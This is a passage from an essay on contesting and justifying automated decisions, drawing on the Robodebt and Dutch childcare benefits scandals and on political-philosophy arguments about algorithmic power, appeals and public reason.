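Recipients had to disprove this themselves. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, describes the design in an overview published in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). People had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. When someone didn't respond, the system averaged their income and raised a debt, usually without anyone looking at the file. By late January 2017 it had done this to 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

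A recipient could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to reconsider the debt. First-level hearings were private, the department usually did not attend, and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. Between 2016 and 2022, 431 decisions from these hearings questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 accepted it in the circumstances, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by a senior Australian judge (Kyrou, 2024). The Canberra Times reports that the commission found the 114 decisions were made without considering the legal provisions that bore on whether averaging was lawful.

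Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, was one of the first people to see the problem clearly. In early 2017 he asked the department for written answers to specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend, and its submissions skipped two of the questions and never addressed whether averaging was lawful. In March, Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department's lawyers decided they had no grounds to challenge the ruling.

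The department then did whatever the tribunal ordered in each case, such as getting better evidence of that person's income, and otherwise ignored the rulings. It told neither the tribunal nor later applicants about Carney's decision, although its duties as a government litigant required it to alert the tribunal. It justified continuing to use averaging by saying that not every tribunal member had rejected it. Holmes thought the department had a clear duty to refer rulings it disagreed with to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and could have considered an appeal. But an appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second level, which usually published its decisions. When staff considered one in May 2018, they recommended against it because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

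Some of this was concealment and some was neglect. The secretary of the Department of Social Services had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal rulings, but was not told about the adverse ones. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted at the commission that she had never read the 2017 ruling, as reported in The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Holmes's report, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), finds that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or raising important ones with senior staff. So each ruling against the government overturned a single debt, and the software went on producing others.

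Two Federal Court cases ended the practice in 2019. In the first, brought by a woman named Masterton, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case. It also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government therefore settled the second case, Amato, but this time the settlement included a public declaration by the court that averaged income was not enough. In November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. It later agreed to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts and refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, roughly 900 for each critical ruling the tribunal had issued.

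### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australian recipients who reached the tribunal often won, but Dutch parents mostly lost because the highest court that heard their cases had itself adopted the faulty rule.

Parents in the Netherlands received childcare benefit in advance and had to show afterwards that they had paid for the childcare, including a contribution of their own. The law didn't specify what should happen if they could account for only part of the cost. The tax authority decided these parents were entitled to nothing and had to repay the whole advance. One parent who couldn't account for €190 had to pay back thousands of euros. The final court of appeal in these disputes, the judicial division of the Council of State, accepted this "all-or-nothing" reading from 2011 until October 2019.

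The judges later investigated their own part in this in an unusually frank report, Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). The first cases had made the strict rule look reasonable. In an early one, the parents could account for only about €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received, and other files contained signs of fraud. The judges settled on an interpretation for such cases, then applied it to parents with much smaller gaps in their records. They believed it prevented them from weighing whether the penalty was proportionate, and later described it as a legal trap of their own making.

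Between 2008 and 2020 the court ruled on 1,591 childcare benefit appeals, about 1,000 of them about benefits that the tax authority had cut to nothing. Increasing a could do little for these parents because r was close to zero for the mistake that mattered. A reviewer who correctly applies a faulty rule will consistently confirm the faulty decisions. The judges had valued consistency for good reason, since it meant that similar cases were decided alike, but some colleagues found it hard to raise their unease about the results.

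The judges had little idea how much the rule harmed families who lost their cases, partly because a different court dealt with debt collection. When the judges asked, the tax authority's representatives assured them that parents could usually get a two-year payment plan based on what they could afford, after which the authority would not collect the rest. But the authority ignored some debts when it calculated what a family could afford, and families on a plan could still face forced collection.

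Judges at the Rotterdam district court had seen the problem and were already reducing repayments in proportion to the parents' mistakes. They explained their reasoning in a letter, which district court and Council of State judges discussed in February 2014. The Council of State's judges didn't change their position and never answered the letter.

From 2015 the judges softened the worst results by encouraging settlements, and parents reached about a hundred. Those families got a better outcome, but nobody recorded the settlements centrally or told the lower courts about them. The judges now think the practice discouraged them from changing the rule itself. Masterton's case in Australia involved a similar temptation, since the easiest way to deal with a strong challenge is often to give the challenger what they want.

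Many parents never received a judgment. Schuurmans (2021), a professor of administrative law who advised on the Council of State's review, was shocked to learn that people had withdrawn 21.2% of district court appeals before the hearing. The figure doesn't distinguish between people who withdrew because they had settled, run out of money or given up.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State finally reinterpreted the law and required the tax authority to consider proportionality. In one of the two cases decided that day, parents had received €15,937 for 2014 and failed to account for €2,174. The judges said the number of similar cases had gradually shown them how serious the consequences were, and they also cited warnings from the national ombudsman and a government advisory council. The rulings left room to reopen old cases, and parliament later added hardship provisions to the law. Tweede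 Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, concluded that parents had never stood a chance and that the administrative courts had for years helped sustain a harsh practice that the law had not required.

The all-or-nothing rule was a legal interpretation that officials applied in bulk, though writers often cite this scandal as a failure of algorithms. The tax authority also used risk profiles that took nationality into account, but these fell outside the parliamentary inquiry's terms of reference, and the data protection authority investigated them separately. The court history therefore provides evidence about how appeals affect a faulty rule, but little about faults in software that selects people for investigation.

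### Looking at the whole system instead

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that the problem is treating each decision as a small court case. Her *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) argues that the standard picture of how online platforms police what users post misrepresents both the scale of moderation and where the important choices happen. In that picture, a platform writes rules like a legislature and moderators apply them to one post after another like judges, so accountability means giving users more chances to appeal.

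A large platform makes so many decisions so quickly that it is certain to get many wrong, but it can choose which kinds of error to favor. If it sets its software to remove posts at the first hint of abuse, it will delete more innocent jokes, and if it waits for near certainty, it will leave more abuse online. It also decides how many moderators to hire for each language and which posts to show to fewer people without removing them. Nobody can tell from a single post whether those choices were sensible. A user can get a deleted joke restored without anyone asking why the software deletes so many jokes in her dialect.

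Douek would therefore have regulators examine how platforms design and run their moderation systems. Platforms might have to publish annual moderation plans, check the quality of their decisions, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations. Such measures can reduce e, while appeals address only errors that have already happened.

The argument applies only partly to decisions about loans and benefits. Having a post taken down usually matters less than losing a year's childcare money, and a low overall error rate is little help to someone facing a wrongful debt. Douek's claim that appeals are a poor way to run the system is easier to defend than a claim that people don't need them would be. The case for an individual right to contest a decision rests partly on what the organisation owes the person affected, whether or not appeals reduce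 its error rate.

Checkers who review quality across the whole system can also choose cases at random, which no appeals process can do. Suppose the lender had independent reviewers re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen decisions out of its 100,000. If 5% of all the decisions were wrong, the reviewers would expect to find about 50 errors, and from that count they could be reasonably confident that the true rate was between 3.6% and 6.4%. The sample would include people who would never have complained and people who were approved but should have been refused.

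But checking a random sample of decisions doesn't guarantee improvement. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, uses internal data from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over American veterans' benefits. For nearly fifteen years, a team of lawyers at the board checked a random sample of about 5% of its judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could fix it before the decision went out.

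Because decisions were selected for checking at random, the researchers could measure the effect of checking by comparing checked decisions with unchecked ones. Checking made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed decisions or how often the court above the board overturned them. Meanwhile, the board was reporting that more than nine in ten of its decisions were accurate. The researchers concluded from internal records that the programme failed mainly because of this reporting. The board used the programme to produce its official accuracy score, so a stricter search for errors would have made its performance look worse.

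Ames and colleagues still support quality checks, and argue that due process, the procedures owed to a person when a decision harms them, should include competent quality management across all cases. But their result means that an organisation can't satisfy that duty just by having a review team. Someone needs to test whether the team's work improves decisions, preferably using a measure that the organisation has no incentive to inflate.

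### When a single appeal exposes a faulty system

Defenders of individual appeals can reply that both scandals include single cases that revealed what was wrong. In an individual appeal, Carney needed only one recipient's file to see that averaging could not prove a debt. A month later, in April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman finished investigating the whole scheme and wrongly reported that its rules correctly reflected the law. Officials had first given the Ombudsman a favourable legal opinion without the earlier, unfavourable one, and when pressed for the earlier opinion, they explained it away with an account that Holmes found to be untrue. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

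This is a good argument against abolishing appeals, but it works best for faults that are visible in a single file. Averaging was such a fault, because the same calculation appeared in every affected case and was legally wrong each time. If a lender's model turned down creditworthy people from one district twice as often as others, each refusal might look ordinary. Applicants normally have access only to their own case, so they could not make the comparison across many cases needed to reveal the pattern.

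The reviewer must also have the power and willingness to question the rule. Carney asked whether the law allowed averaging at all, whereas the Council of State spent years asking whether parents had met a condition that it had already approved. Someone also has to bring the case to such a reviewer. Holmes noted that challenging a Robodebt took confidence and some understanding of what had happened, and that it was almost impossible to get that understanding from the department's documents.

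Even a correct ruling on the rule achieves little if the officials who could act on it never see it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level welfare rulings with significant legal conclusions, and that both departments set up systems to bring important rulings to senior officials. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, which suggests that it did not expect better appeals to be enough. The Australian Government accepted all of the recommendations, at least in principle.

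According to Kyrou, the law creating the new tribunal was meant to turn individual cases into warnings. It requires the tribunal's president to publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications and to inform ministers of systemic problems. The tribunal can compel departments to attend hearings, so they can't stay away as one did with Carney. A senior panel can take cases that raise wider issues, and other members generally have to take its decisions into account in similar cases. The law also revives the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that lost its funding in 2015, just as Robodebt was starting.

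Kyrou believes that with these powers the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017. He admits that a department could still avoid a senior panel ruling by offering the applicant a good enough settlement. But he says the president could alert ministers and ask the council to investigate at the same time, so settling one case would no longer end scrutiny of the issue. This seems the most valuable change, since settlements helped to delay reform in the Netherlands and Masterton's case nearly ended the same way. It depends on the president noticing the pattern before the cases are settled.

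The new tribunal opened in October 2024, and departments still largely decide for themselves what to do with its rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four large agencies that year and found that most had no agency-wide method for learning from tribunal cases. The agencies made particularly poor use of settled cases. In August 2024, the old tribunal cast doubt on another method of assigning people's income to benefit periods. The Department of Social Services announced in October that it would keep reviewing the affected debts according to its own reading of the law. This time it said so publicly, so other people with such debts could at least find out that the tribunal disagreed.

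## What can be wrong with an automated decision that is accurate?

The Australian and Dutch governments took money from people based on bad arithmetic and a misreading of the law, so their mistakes are easy to identify. Suppose the bank makes no such mistake. Its figures about the loan applicant are right, her score of 0.73 matches how often people like her repay, and the loan officer applies the 0.80 cutoff as its policy requires. A reviewer who checked the file would confirm the refusal.

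Several philosophers and legal scholars think she could still have a good complaint. They think the wrong lies in the bank's power over her, or in the combined power of all the lenders who rely on the same score, and better predictions don't remove that power.

### Three values and three standards

Lazar faulted other critics for not saying when algorithmic power is acceptable, and he bases his own answer on three values. He defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Relational equality, which is distinct from equality of wealth, means that people treat one another as moral equals and live under institutions that support this. Collective self-determination means that members of a society jointly shape the arrangements they live under. Power over other people presumptively conflicts with all three values, so whoever holds it has to justify it.

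Good results are not enough to justify a decision. A company might have made only wise decisions so far about what its users may post. But if nothing obliges it to continue, users still run the risk that it will stop. And if the company alone settles what counts as wise, users who disagree are its subordinates, however well it treats them. In a cost-benefit analysis, the benefits might outweigh these objections. Lazar accepts that reasoning in a grave emergency. Otherwise, he thinks the company should fix the problems behind the objections if it can do so without an unreasonable burden.

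Three standards follow, which Lazar phrases as questions about what power does, how its holder uses it and who holds it.

- *Justified ends:* the power serves a purpose worth serving.
- *Legitimate procedure:* rules limit the holder, and the people subject to the power can check and enforce those rules.
- *Proper authority:* the holder has a right to the power. For the power to govern, Lazar thinks this right has to come from the community concerned, through democratic procedures.

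Procedure matters partly because it tends to produce better decisions, and partly because an applicant who can force the bank to follow its rules has some power over it.

Lazar illustrates the third standard with Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. He finds its rulings often justified, or at least reasonable, and its procedures impeccable. But Facebook created the board on its own initiative, so in his view it has no authority to govern the people who post there, and better rulings would not give it any. In the Robodebt case, by contrast, an elected government was entitled to recover benefits it had overpaid, and that aim was reasonable, but the department used an unlawful method that most recipients had little chance of challenging.

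The bank has a decent reply to much of this. Lazar puts all power to these questions but is strictest about governing, by which he means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of a community or institution. He also concedes that where somebody properly has sole authority over a matter, the questions of who may decide and how are trivial: that person may, however she likes. The bank can say that it is only deciding what to do with its own money. (Strictly, much of the money belongs to depositors, and the bank lends it under a public licence, which gives the public some say in the terms.)

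The reply seems mostly right for one small lender among many. It gets weaker as a lender's market share grows, or as more lenders adopt the same score, because whoever decides which people can borrow at all sets terms for a large part of their lives. This fits with how Lazar measures power, which is by how much is at stake for people, how wide a range of their choices the power covers and how concentrated it is. He counts small effects on very many people as well as large effects on a few.

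### Power that people can challenge

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who helped revive the republican tradition, has a more demanding idea of freedom. He holds that a person is free in a choice only if nobody is able to interfere in it "at their pleasure". The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could. Pettit calls the absence of such power non-domination.

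Every society needs powerful institutions, so republicans need a way for power to exist without dominating anyone. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) argues that contestation provides this, and compares citizens to the editors of a newspaper. Citizens jointly author policy through elections, and between elections individuals and groups act as editors by challenging decisions that serve only a faction.

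Newspaper editors control what appears even when they change nothing, because writers censor themselves when they expect editors to reject or rewrite an article. Editors also share responsibility for every article they let through, since they could have stepped in. The appeals calculation in the previous section counted only the errors that reviewers corrected, which are the equivalent of an editor's rewrites. If an insurer approves more treatment because it doesn't want to lose appeals, patients who never appeal benefit too, but that calculation leaves them out.

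But organisations restrain themselves only if losing a case has consequences for them. The Australian department obeyed each tribunal ruling in the individual case but kept averaging in others, so hundreds of rulings against it did very little to restrain it.

On Pettit's account, a challenger needs roughly three things. She needs a basis for the challenge, which requires reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, even if they weigh them differently, and enough openness to see what the decision-maker did and how it defends its decision. She also needs a channel, such as a court, a tribunal, an ombudsman or a campaigning organisation. Finally, she needs a hearing from a body that people on all sides trust to be impartial.

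The basis matters because Pettit wants people to be able to win by argument instead of force, and nobody can argue with a decision-maker that acts without coherent reasons. He uses this point against government by referendum. His example is abstract, but it works as well with three loan officers who vote on three statements.

| Officer | Her income is steady | A steady income is enough for a loan | We should lend to her |
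|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer is consistent, but the majority has accepted both reasons for lending and then refused the loan. The bank as a whole therefore has no reasoning for the applicant to rebut. A small committee can notice the contradiction and reconsider, but Pettit argues that an electorate voting in successive referendums can't, and that its decisions would be "as capricious as the wind and the weather".

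A scoring model won't contradict itself in this way, which counts in its favour. But the refusal followed from the bank's rule, and the applicant objects to the rule itself. If the reviewer may check only whether her file is correct and the score is below 0.80, she has a way to appeal and a body to hear her, but nothing she is allowed to say will help. When decisions are accurate, people must be able to challenge the threshold and the choice of what to predict. Lazar likewise thinks people must be able to contest the norms behind judgements as well as single judgements, because societies make moral progress that way and because it respects people's standing as equals.

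A single complaints desk also falls rather short of republican standards. Pettit (2024) describes how citizens of the Roman republic ran the courts without direct control by officials, appealed to tribunes or popular assemblies against abuse, and gathered in the forum to protest, often riotously. Several people also held each office, so citizens could get some officeholders to act against others.

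Pettit designed his scheme for governments, whose decisions are supposed to rest on reasons the public shares. A private lender doesn't obviously owe its customers such reasons. But Pettit's definition of freedom covers interference by anyone, so a republican can't ignore private lenders. Whether the law should require them to base their decisions on something like public reasons is an open question, and the case for doing so is stronger if people can't easily borrow elsewhere.

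### A risk of interference, or the mere possibility

Lazar rejects the republican idea of liberty in favour of a probabilistic one, on which a person's liberty depends on how likely others are to interfere with her wrongfully. He doesn't think anyone can eliminate the possibility of domination, or should try. Any large enough group of neighbours could band together against one household, for instance, and a state strong enough to make that impossible would be a worse threat than the neighbours. He also objects that non-domination combines several concerns, which he thinks explain more when kept apart as liberty, equality and self-determination.

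The case of the kind master is difficult for the probabilistic view. Goldwater reports that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a view of this type, concede that whether a slave suffers interference then depends on likelihood and contingent fact. Pettit thinks this can't explain why slavery is unfreedom. Lazar can answer that a slave whose master is reliably kind is still nobody's equal. That seems a good answer, though it means that liberty alone isn't grounds for condemning every case that republicans use it to condemn.

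The earlier lender, whose appeals left 4,600 errors uncorrected, best illustrates the difference for appeals. Suppose it could close its appeals office and spend the money on a better model that made only 4,000 errors. If all that counts is the risk of a wrongful refusal, the lender should do it. Pettit would object that applicants have lost their only power over the lender and now depend on its continuing to maintain the model. Lazar can reach the same conclusion, but only by relying on relational equality.

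So the dispute about liberty bears less on whether people should have appeals than on what kind they should have and how many resources those appeals should get. A republican will be suspicious of any appeal that the bank offers voluntarily, because the bank can withdraw it or replace a reviewer who finds against it too often. On this view, the applicant needs a right that the bank can't revoke and a reviewer it can't dismiss, even if the bank has never abused its position. On the probabilistic view, safeguards can vary in strength, so a quick check may be enough for a deleted post, while a family that stands to lose its childcare benefit may need a full hearing.

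Probability is likely the better guide to where a limited number of reviewers should spend their time, since a theory that objects to every unchecked possibility gives little help in ranking those possibilities. But probability can't be the only guide, because a lender with a good enough model could then abolish appeals.

### One filter for every employer

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a rule can be harmless when one organisation uses it but wrong when everybody does. They begin with an employer who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but they think it wrongs the people it excludes only if it covers for racism or sexism, or if the employer had announced different criteria that people relied on.

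Creel and Hellman's argument depends on what "arbitrary" means. It could mean that no rule governs the decision, but software follows rules. It could mean that the decision doesn't serve the public or the applicant, but then the complaint depends on the employer having a duty to serve them, and that duty would need defending. The remaining possibility is that the rule serves the employer's own aims poorly. An applicant who objects on that ground is claiming that the employer owes it to her to pursue his own profit competently, which Creel and Hellman find an odd thing to owe a stranger. They confine the argument to fields such as private hiring and lending, where decision-makers aren't bound by specific criteria as a welfare office is by law.

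In a hypothetical example, ten employers each use a filter that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and the same qualified people apply to all ten. If the filters err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same filter and it treats an application the same way each time, the chance is 20%.

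| Filters in use | Wrongful rejections | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent filters | 20,000 | In effect, nobody |
| Nine employers share one, the tenth has its own | 20,000 | 400 |
| All ten share one | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The total number of wrongful rejections and each employer's error rate are the same in every row, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time would see no difference. In the last row, however, 8,000 people can choose among ten interviews and 2,000 people can't get one. The middle row shows how much it helps to have one employer that uses a different filter, although the people whom only that employer accepts still have just one interview. Real filters fall between the extremes, since employers look for many of the same things.

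Employers can end up using the same filter because they buy it from the same vendor. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used one screening product, HireVue. Breaking up a dominant vendor might not solve the problem, because rival vendors often train their models on the same data and the models then make the same mistakes. For example, many of the best image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled pictures, rely too heavily on background textures. Such classifiers have confidently labelled a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion. Records of borrowers and employees are harder to get than photographs, so lenders and employers may have even fewer datasets to choose from.

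This harm can occur without any error. Creel and Hellman are troubled that a person loses access to an important part of life, and they think anyone who shuts people out on that scale needs a justification. An accurate filter has a justification that a filter that doesn't work lacks, because it helps companies get what they want. But Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough when the person rejected can't find work or credit anywhere.

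They suggest that each employer break up the pattern by keeping several equally good models and picking one at random for each decision. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them qualified. One model selects every qualified person except Juan, and another selects every qualified person except Alice. Each makes one mistake in 1,000, so the employer has no reason to prefer either, and choosing between them at random gives both Juan and Alice a chance without reducing accuracy.

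This is an attractive remedy for borderline cases. It does less for someone whom every good model rates as likely to default, because the draw makes no difference when the models agree. If that person has a complaint, it is that access to credit depends entirely on lenders' estimates of what will be profitable, and the remedy would have to be something like a public lender or a duty to serve. The shared filter also weakens the bank's claim that it is deciding only about its own money. A vendor whose score every bank uses comes close to governing who may borrow, though nobody authorised it to.

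### When nobody should use the system

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had flagged Black people as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS to decide who stays in jail before trial if ProPublica had found no such disparity.

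Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of objection: those about how defendants fare relative to one another, those about what the state owes every defendant, and those about the criminal justice system as a whole. He argues that comparisons between groups have crowded out the rest. One neglected objection is that detaining people because of what they might do is "precrime". Critics of such detention hold that the state should treat people as responsible agents who can still choose to obey the law. Narayanan doesn't take a side, but he thinks people should be arguing about it.

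Better predictions can't resolve the argument. Suppose that 70 of every 100 defendants whom a court detains as high risk would have committed a crime if released. A more accurate model would reduce the number of the other 30, but it wouldn't justify detaining the 70, who have not yet committed the crimes the court is detaining them to prevent. Lenders also act on predictions, but they have to, because they lend money now and are repaid later, and the people they turn down remain free. Whether a prediction-based decision is objectionable therefore depends on what the decision-maker does to people because of the prediction.

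The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (LPE Project), divides the field along similar lines. A first wave of researchers tried to improve existing systems, and a second asks whether anyone should use them at all and, if so, who should govern them. First-wave researchers found that facial recognition often failed on minority faces and worked to make it more accurate. Second-wave researchers replied that if the police use the technology to oppress people, greater accuracy makes the oppression worse. Pasquale's earlier essay *Odd Numbers* (Real Life) quotes the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who struggled to see why anyone would want to make Black communities easier to identify in systems "disproportionately used for surveillance".

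Pasquale mentions an Indian lending app that lowers the scores of people who engage in political activity. Even if activists did default more often, the lender would be penalizing people for taking part in politics. He also quotes research on Kenyan loan apps that cost borrowers as much as 100% a year. An app could predict perfectly who will repay at that price and still lead borrowers into perpetual debt.

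Pasquale suggests that governments ban such systems or license them for "socially productive uses", but doesn't say what makes a use socially productive. Lazar's standards help answer that question. If the purpose is unjustified, as it is when a lender penalises political activity, no appeal process can make the system acceptable, and greater accuracy only serves that purpose better. If the purpose is sound but no legitimate body has authorised or can check the use, there is a case for waiting until one has.

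Anyone who proposes a ban also has to consider what will replace the software. If a court stops using COMPAS but still detains people it considers dangerous, judges will make the predictions themselves. The precrime objection applies equally to them, because it is an objection to preventive detention. Hiring is different because employers could simply stop using the software. Narayanan describes video interviews in which candidates for low-paid jobs answer questions to a camera and software rates their personality. In one journalistic test, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score considerably. Narayanan thinks candidates would suffer an indignity even if the tools treated every group alike, since they have to work out how to get a high score from a machine to get a job in a shop. By his account, ordinary interviews are not very effective either, so employers would lose little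 by dropping the tools.

### Are officials any better?

A defender of automation can accept everything republican theorists say about power and still argue that it favors automation. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent, or a judge who sets bail by instinct, can interfere with people more or less at will, and nobody can inspect the instinct behind the decision. Accurate software applies one rule to everybody and leaves a record, so people who worry about domination ought to prefer it. This objection is harder to answer than the claim that software is cheap or efficient, because it appeals to the same value as the critics do.

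The usual reply is that automation moves the discretion to somebody else. If 100 loan officers each decide 1,000 cases, a prejudiced one can harm 1,000 people, who may get a fairer hearing at another branch. If a manager sets the threshold for all 100,000 cases, applicants face the same threshold at every branch. The manager can raise it from 0.80 to 0.85 overnight without any officer agreeing or even knowing. Zuckerberg's control of the News Feed, which Lazar discusses, is an extreme case.

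Lazar adds that governing by law has advantages that nobody had to design, which he calls accidental virtues. People mostly obey laws voluntarily, so a government has to publish them, and anyone can then criticise them. People can also disobey, and sometimes do so together and in public. Software can enforce rules that are never published, and it doesn't need people to cooperate. Lazar imagines an online world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. The software applies the rules without error, and nobody is threatened or punished. We would still want to know what gave the designers the right to choose the rules.

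Some newer systems don't reduce discretion even in the way the defender has in mind. Companies train language models on broad written principles that overlap and conflict, and Lazar points out that the model does most of the interpreting. A lender that asked such a model whether an applicant seemed reliable would be replacing the loan officer's discretion with the model's, and nobody can hold the model accountable for how it uses that discretion.

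The defender can answer part of this by pointing out that managers set lending policy long before scoring models existed, and loan officers then added their own prejudices. Automation may therefore remove one source of arbitrary power without creating another. That is right if the bank publishes its rule, can't change it without notice, and has to defend it before an independent body. Under those conditions, a scored applicant may well be less subject to arbitrary power than one assessed by a loan officer in 1970.

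Even then, she loses the chance that an official will refuse to apply a harsh rule, as the Rotterdam judges did in the Dutch benefits cases. Software programmed with the highest court's all-or-nothing rule would have demanded the full amount from all of those parents, and every demand would have been accurate under that rule.

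## What reasons must a decision-maker be able to give?

The Dutch tax authority could have truthfully told each of those parents that they had to repay everything because they had failed to account for some of their childcare costs. That would have explained the demand, but it would not have given anyone a reason to accept the authority's rule that such a failure required full repayment.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) also uses the example of a refused loan to ask what would count as a good enough reason. Once the bank has given its account, the customer has to accept or reject it, a stage that Binns thinks writers on accountability often neglect. The bank might cite the past success of its statistical methods, the scientific rigour of a psychometric test or, more fancifully, divine providence, but each of these reasons would fail to convince some customers.

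### From disagreement to public reason

Binns starts from the claim that every automated decision rests on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. Some of these assumptions are about knowledge. For example, some online lenders have scored applicants on how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly in forms. They assume that a correlation is a good enough basis for a decision, even if nobody knows what causes it. Other assumptions are about values. Whether it is fair to judge an applicant by how other people with similar files behaved is a moral question, and so is how far a lender should adjust its model to avoid marking down groups that have suffered discrimination.

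If accountability means giving reasons, a decision-maker should disclose the assumptions behind its decision. A bank that refuses a loan would have to explain where its data came from, how often its model errs in each direction, why its threshold is reasonable and what it has done about discrimination. But the applicant may understand all of this and still object. She may think that nobody should be refused a loan because of what strangers did with theirs, and the bank may disagree without either side being ignorant or dishonest.

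When the bank and the applicant hold different standards, someone's standards have to prevail. If the bank's always do, accountability merely approves whatever the bank wanted. If the applicant's always do, anyone with unusual enough views can veto even the most accurate and carefully run system.

Political philosophers face the same difficulty with laws, which bind people who disagree about religion and morality. Many of them answer with public reason, the requirement that rules be justified on grounds all reasonable people could accept. Binns borrows an example from David Estlund, in which nobody may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope has direct knowledge of God's will. A reason can therefore be true and still not justify coercion. Binns concludes that a decision-maker must be able to account for its system by standards of knowledge and value that all reasonable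 people could accept.

Decision-subjects must meet this test too. Suppose landlords have long favoured members of one religion, and a rental agency removes that bias from its scoring software. A member of the favoured group who now struggles to find a flat has lost an advantage, but can't give others an acceptable reason for restoring it.

### Sorting the bank's reasons

Binns doesn't give a full list of shared principles. Equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity are likely candidates, and citizens would work out the rest by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. The test gives roughly these results for the refused loan.

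| Reason the bank might give | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Her debts take up much of her income | Passes | Anyone can see why this affects repayment |
| About 27% of past borrowers with her score defaulted | Passes if true | Outsiders can check it against the bank's records |
| The bank must limit its losses to protect depositors | Passes | Savers and borrowers both need solvent banks |
| The model gave her a low score | Fails | It gives her nothing to assess |
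| The bank's founder considered borrowing sinful | Fails | Others can reasonably reject the doctrine |
| People of her religion are a bad risk | Fails | It denies her equal treatment, whatever the statistics |
| People in her postcode default more often | In dispute | It may be true, but she didn't cause her neighbours' defaults |
| People who neglect capital letters default more often | In dispute | Nobody may know why, and it may penalise poor schooling |
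| 0.80 is the right cutoff | In dispute | Reasonable people weigh refusals and defaults differently |

The disputed reasons mix questions of fact with questions of fairness. Binns discusses a similar case from European insurance law, in which being a woman correlated with careful driving but did not cause it. Someone who thinks that only causes justify treating people differently will reject the correlation as a justification, however reliable it is. Public reason can at least separate the two questions in the argument about postcodes. The bank can show from its records whether defaults cluster by postcode, and the parties can then argue about whether an applicant should be disadvantaged for living near people who defaulted.

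Some models are so complex that the bank can't say why they produced a particular score. Binns thinks that if a decision-maker can only say that a neural network produced the result, we may decide that its justification fails by default. But an account can also cover a system's goals, which the bank knows even if the model's workings are obscure. For a search engine, it may matter more whether the company is trying to promote popular, authentic or novel results than exactly how the software ranks them.

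### Reasons for the output, the rule and the system

The bank can give reasons at three levels, and an applicant needs one at whichever level she wants to challenge.

| What the reason supports | The applicant's question | A possible answer | In a typical refusal notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output | Why did I score 0.73? | Card debt and a short credit history lowered the score | Partly |
| The rule | Why count card debt, and why refuse below 0.80? | Card debt predicts default, and each default costs four times what a repaid loan earns | No |
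| The system | Why decide loans by score at all? | Scores predict repayment better than loan officers did | No |

American credit law requires lenders to tell people the "principal reasons" for a refusal. A notice might list high card debt and a short credit history, which broadly explains the output but not why the bank set the cutoff where it did. The European Union's AI Act goes a little further. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* quotes the Act's requirement that people be able to learn the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". An applicant could then learn that the bank relied on a score, but not necessarily why it chose to.

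Some notices don't even explain the output. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received denials for "failure to cooperate". State senator Vi Simpson complained that applicants had once been able to phone a caseworker, who would tell them which document or signature was missing.

### What the applicant needs a reason for

Simpson's complaint appears in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which defends an individual right to reasons without relying on public reason. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced the IMPACT model to help identify bad teachers, and teachers dismissed partly because of it couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

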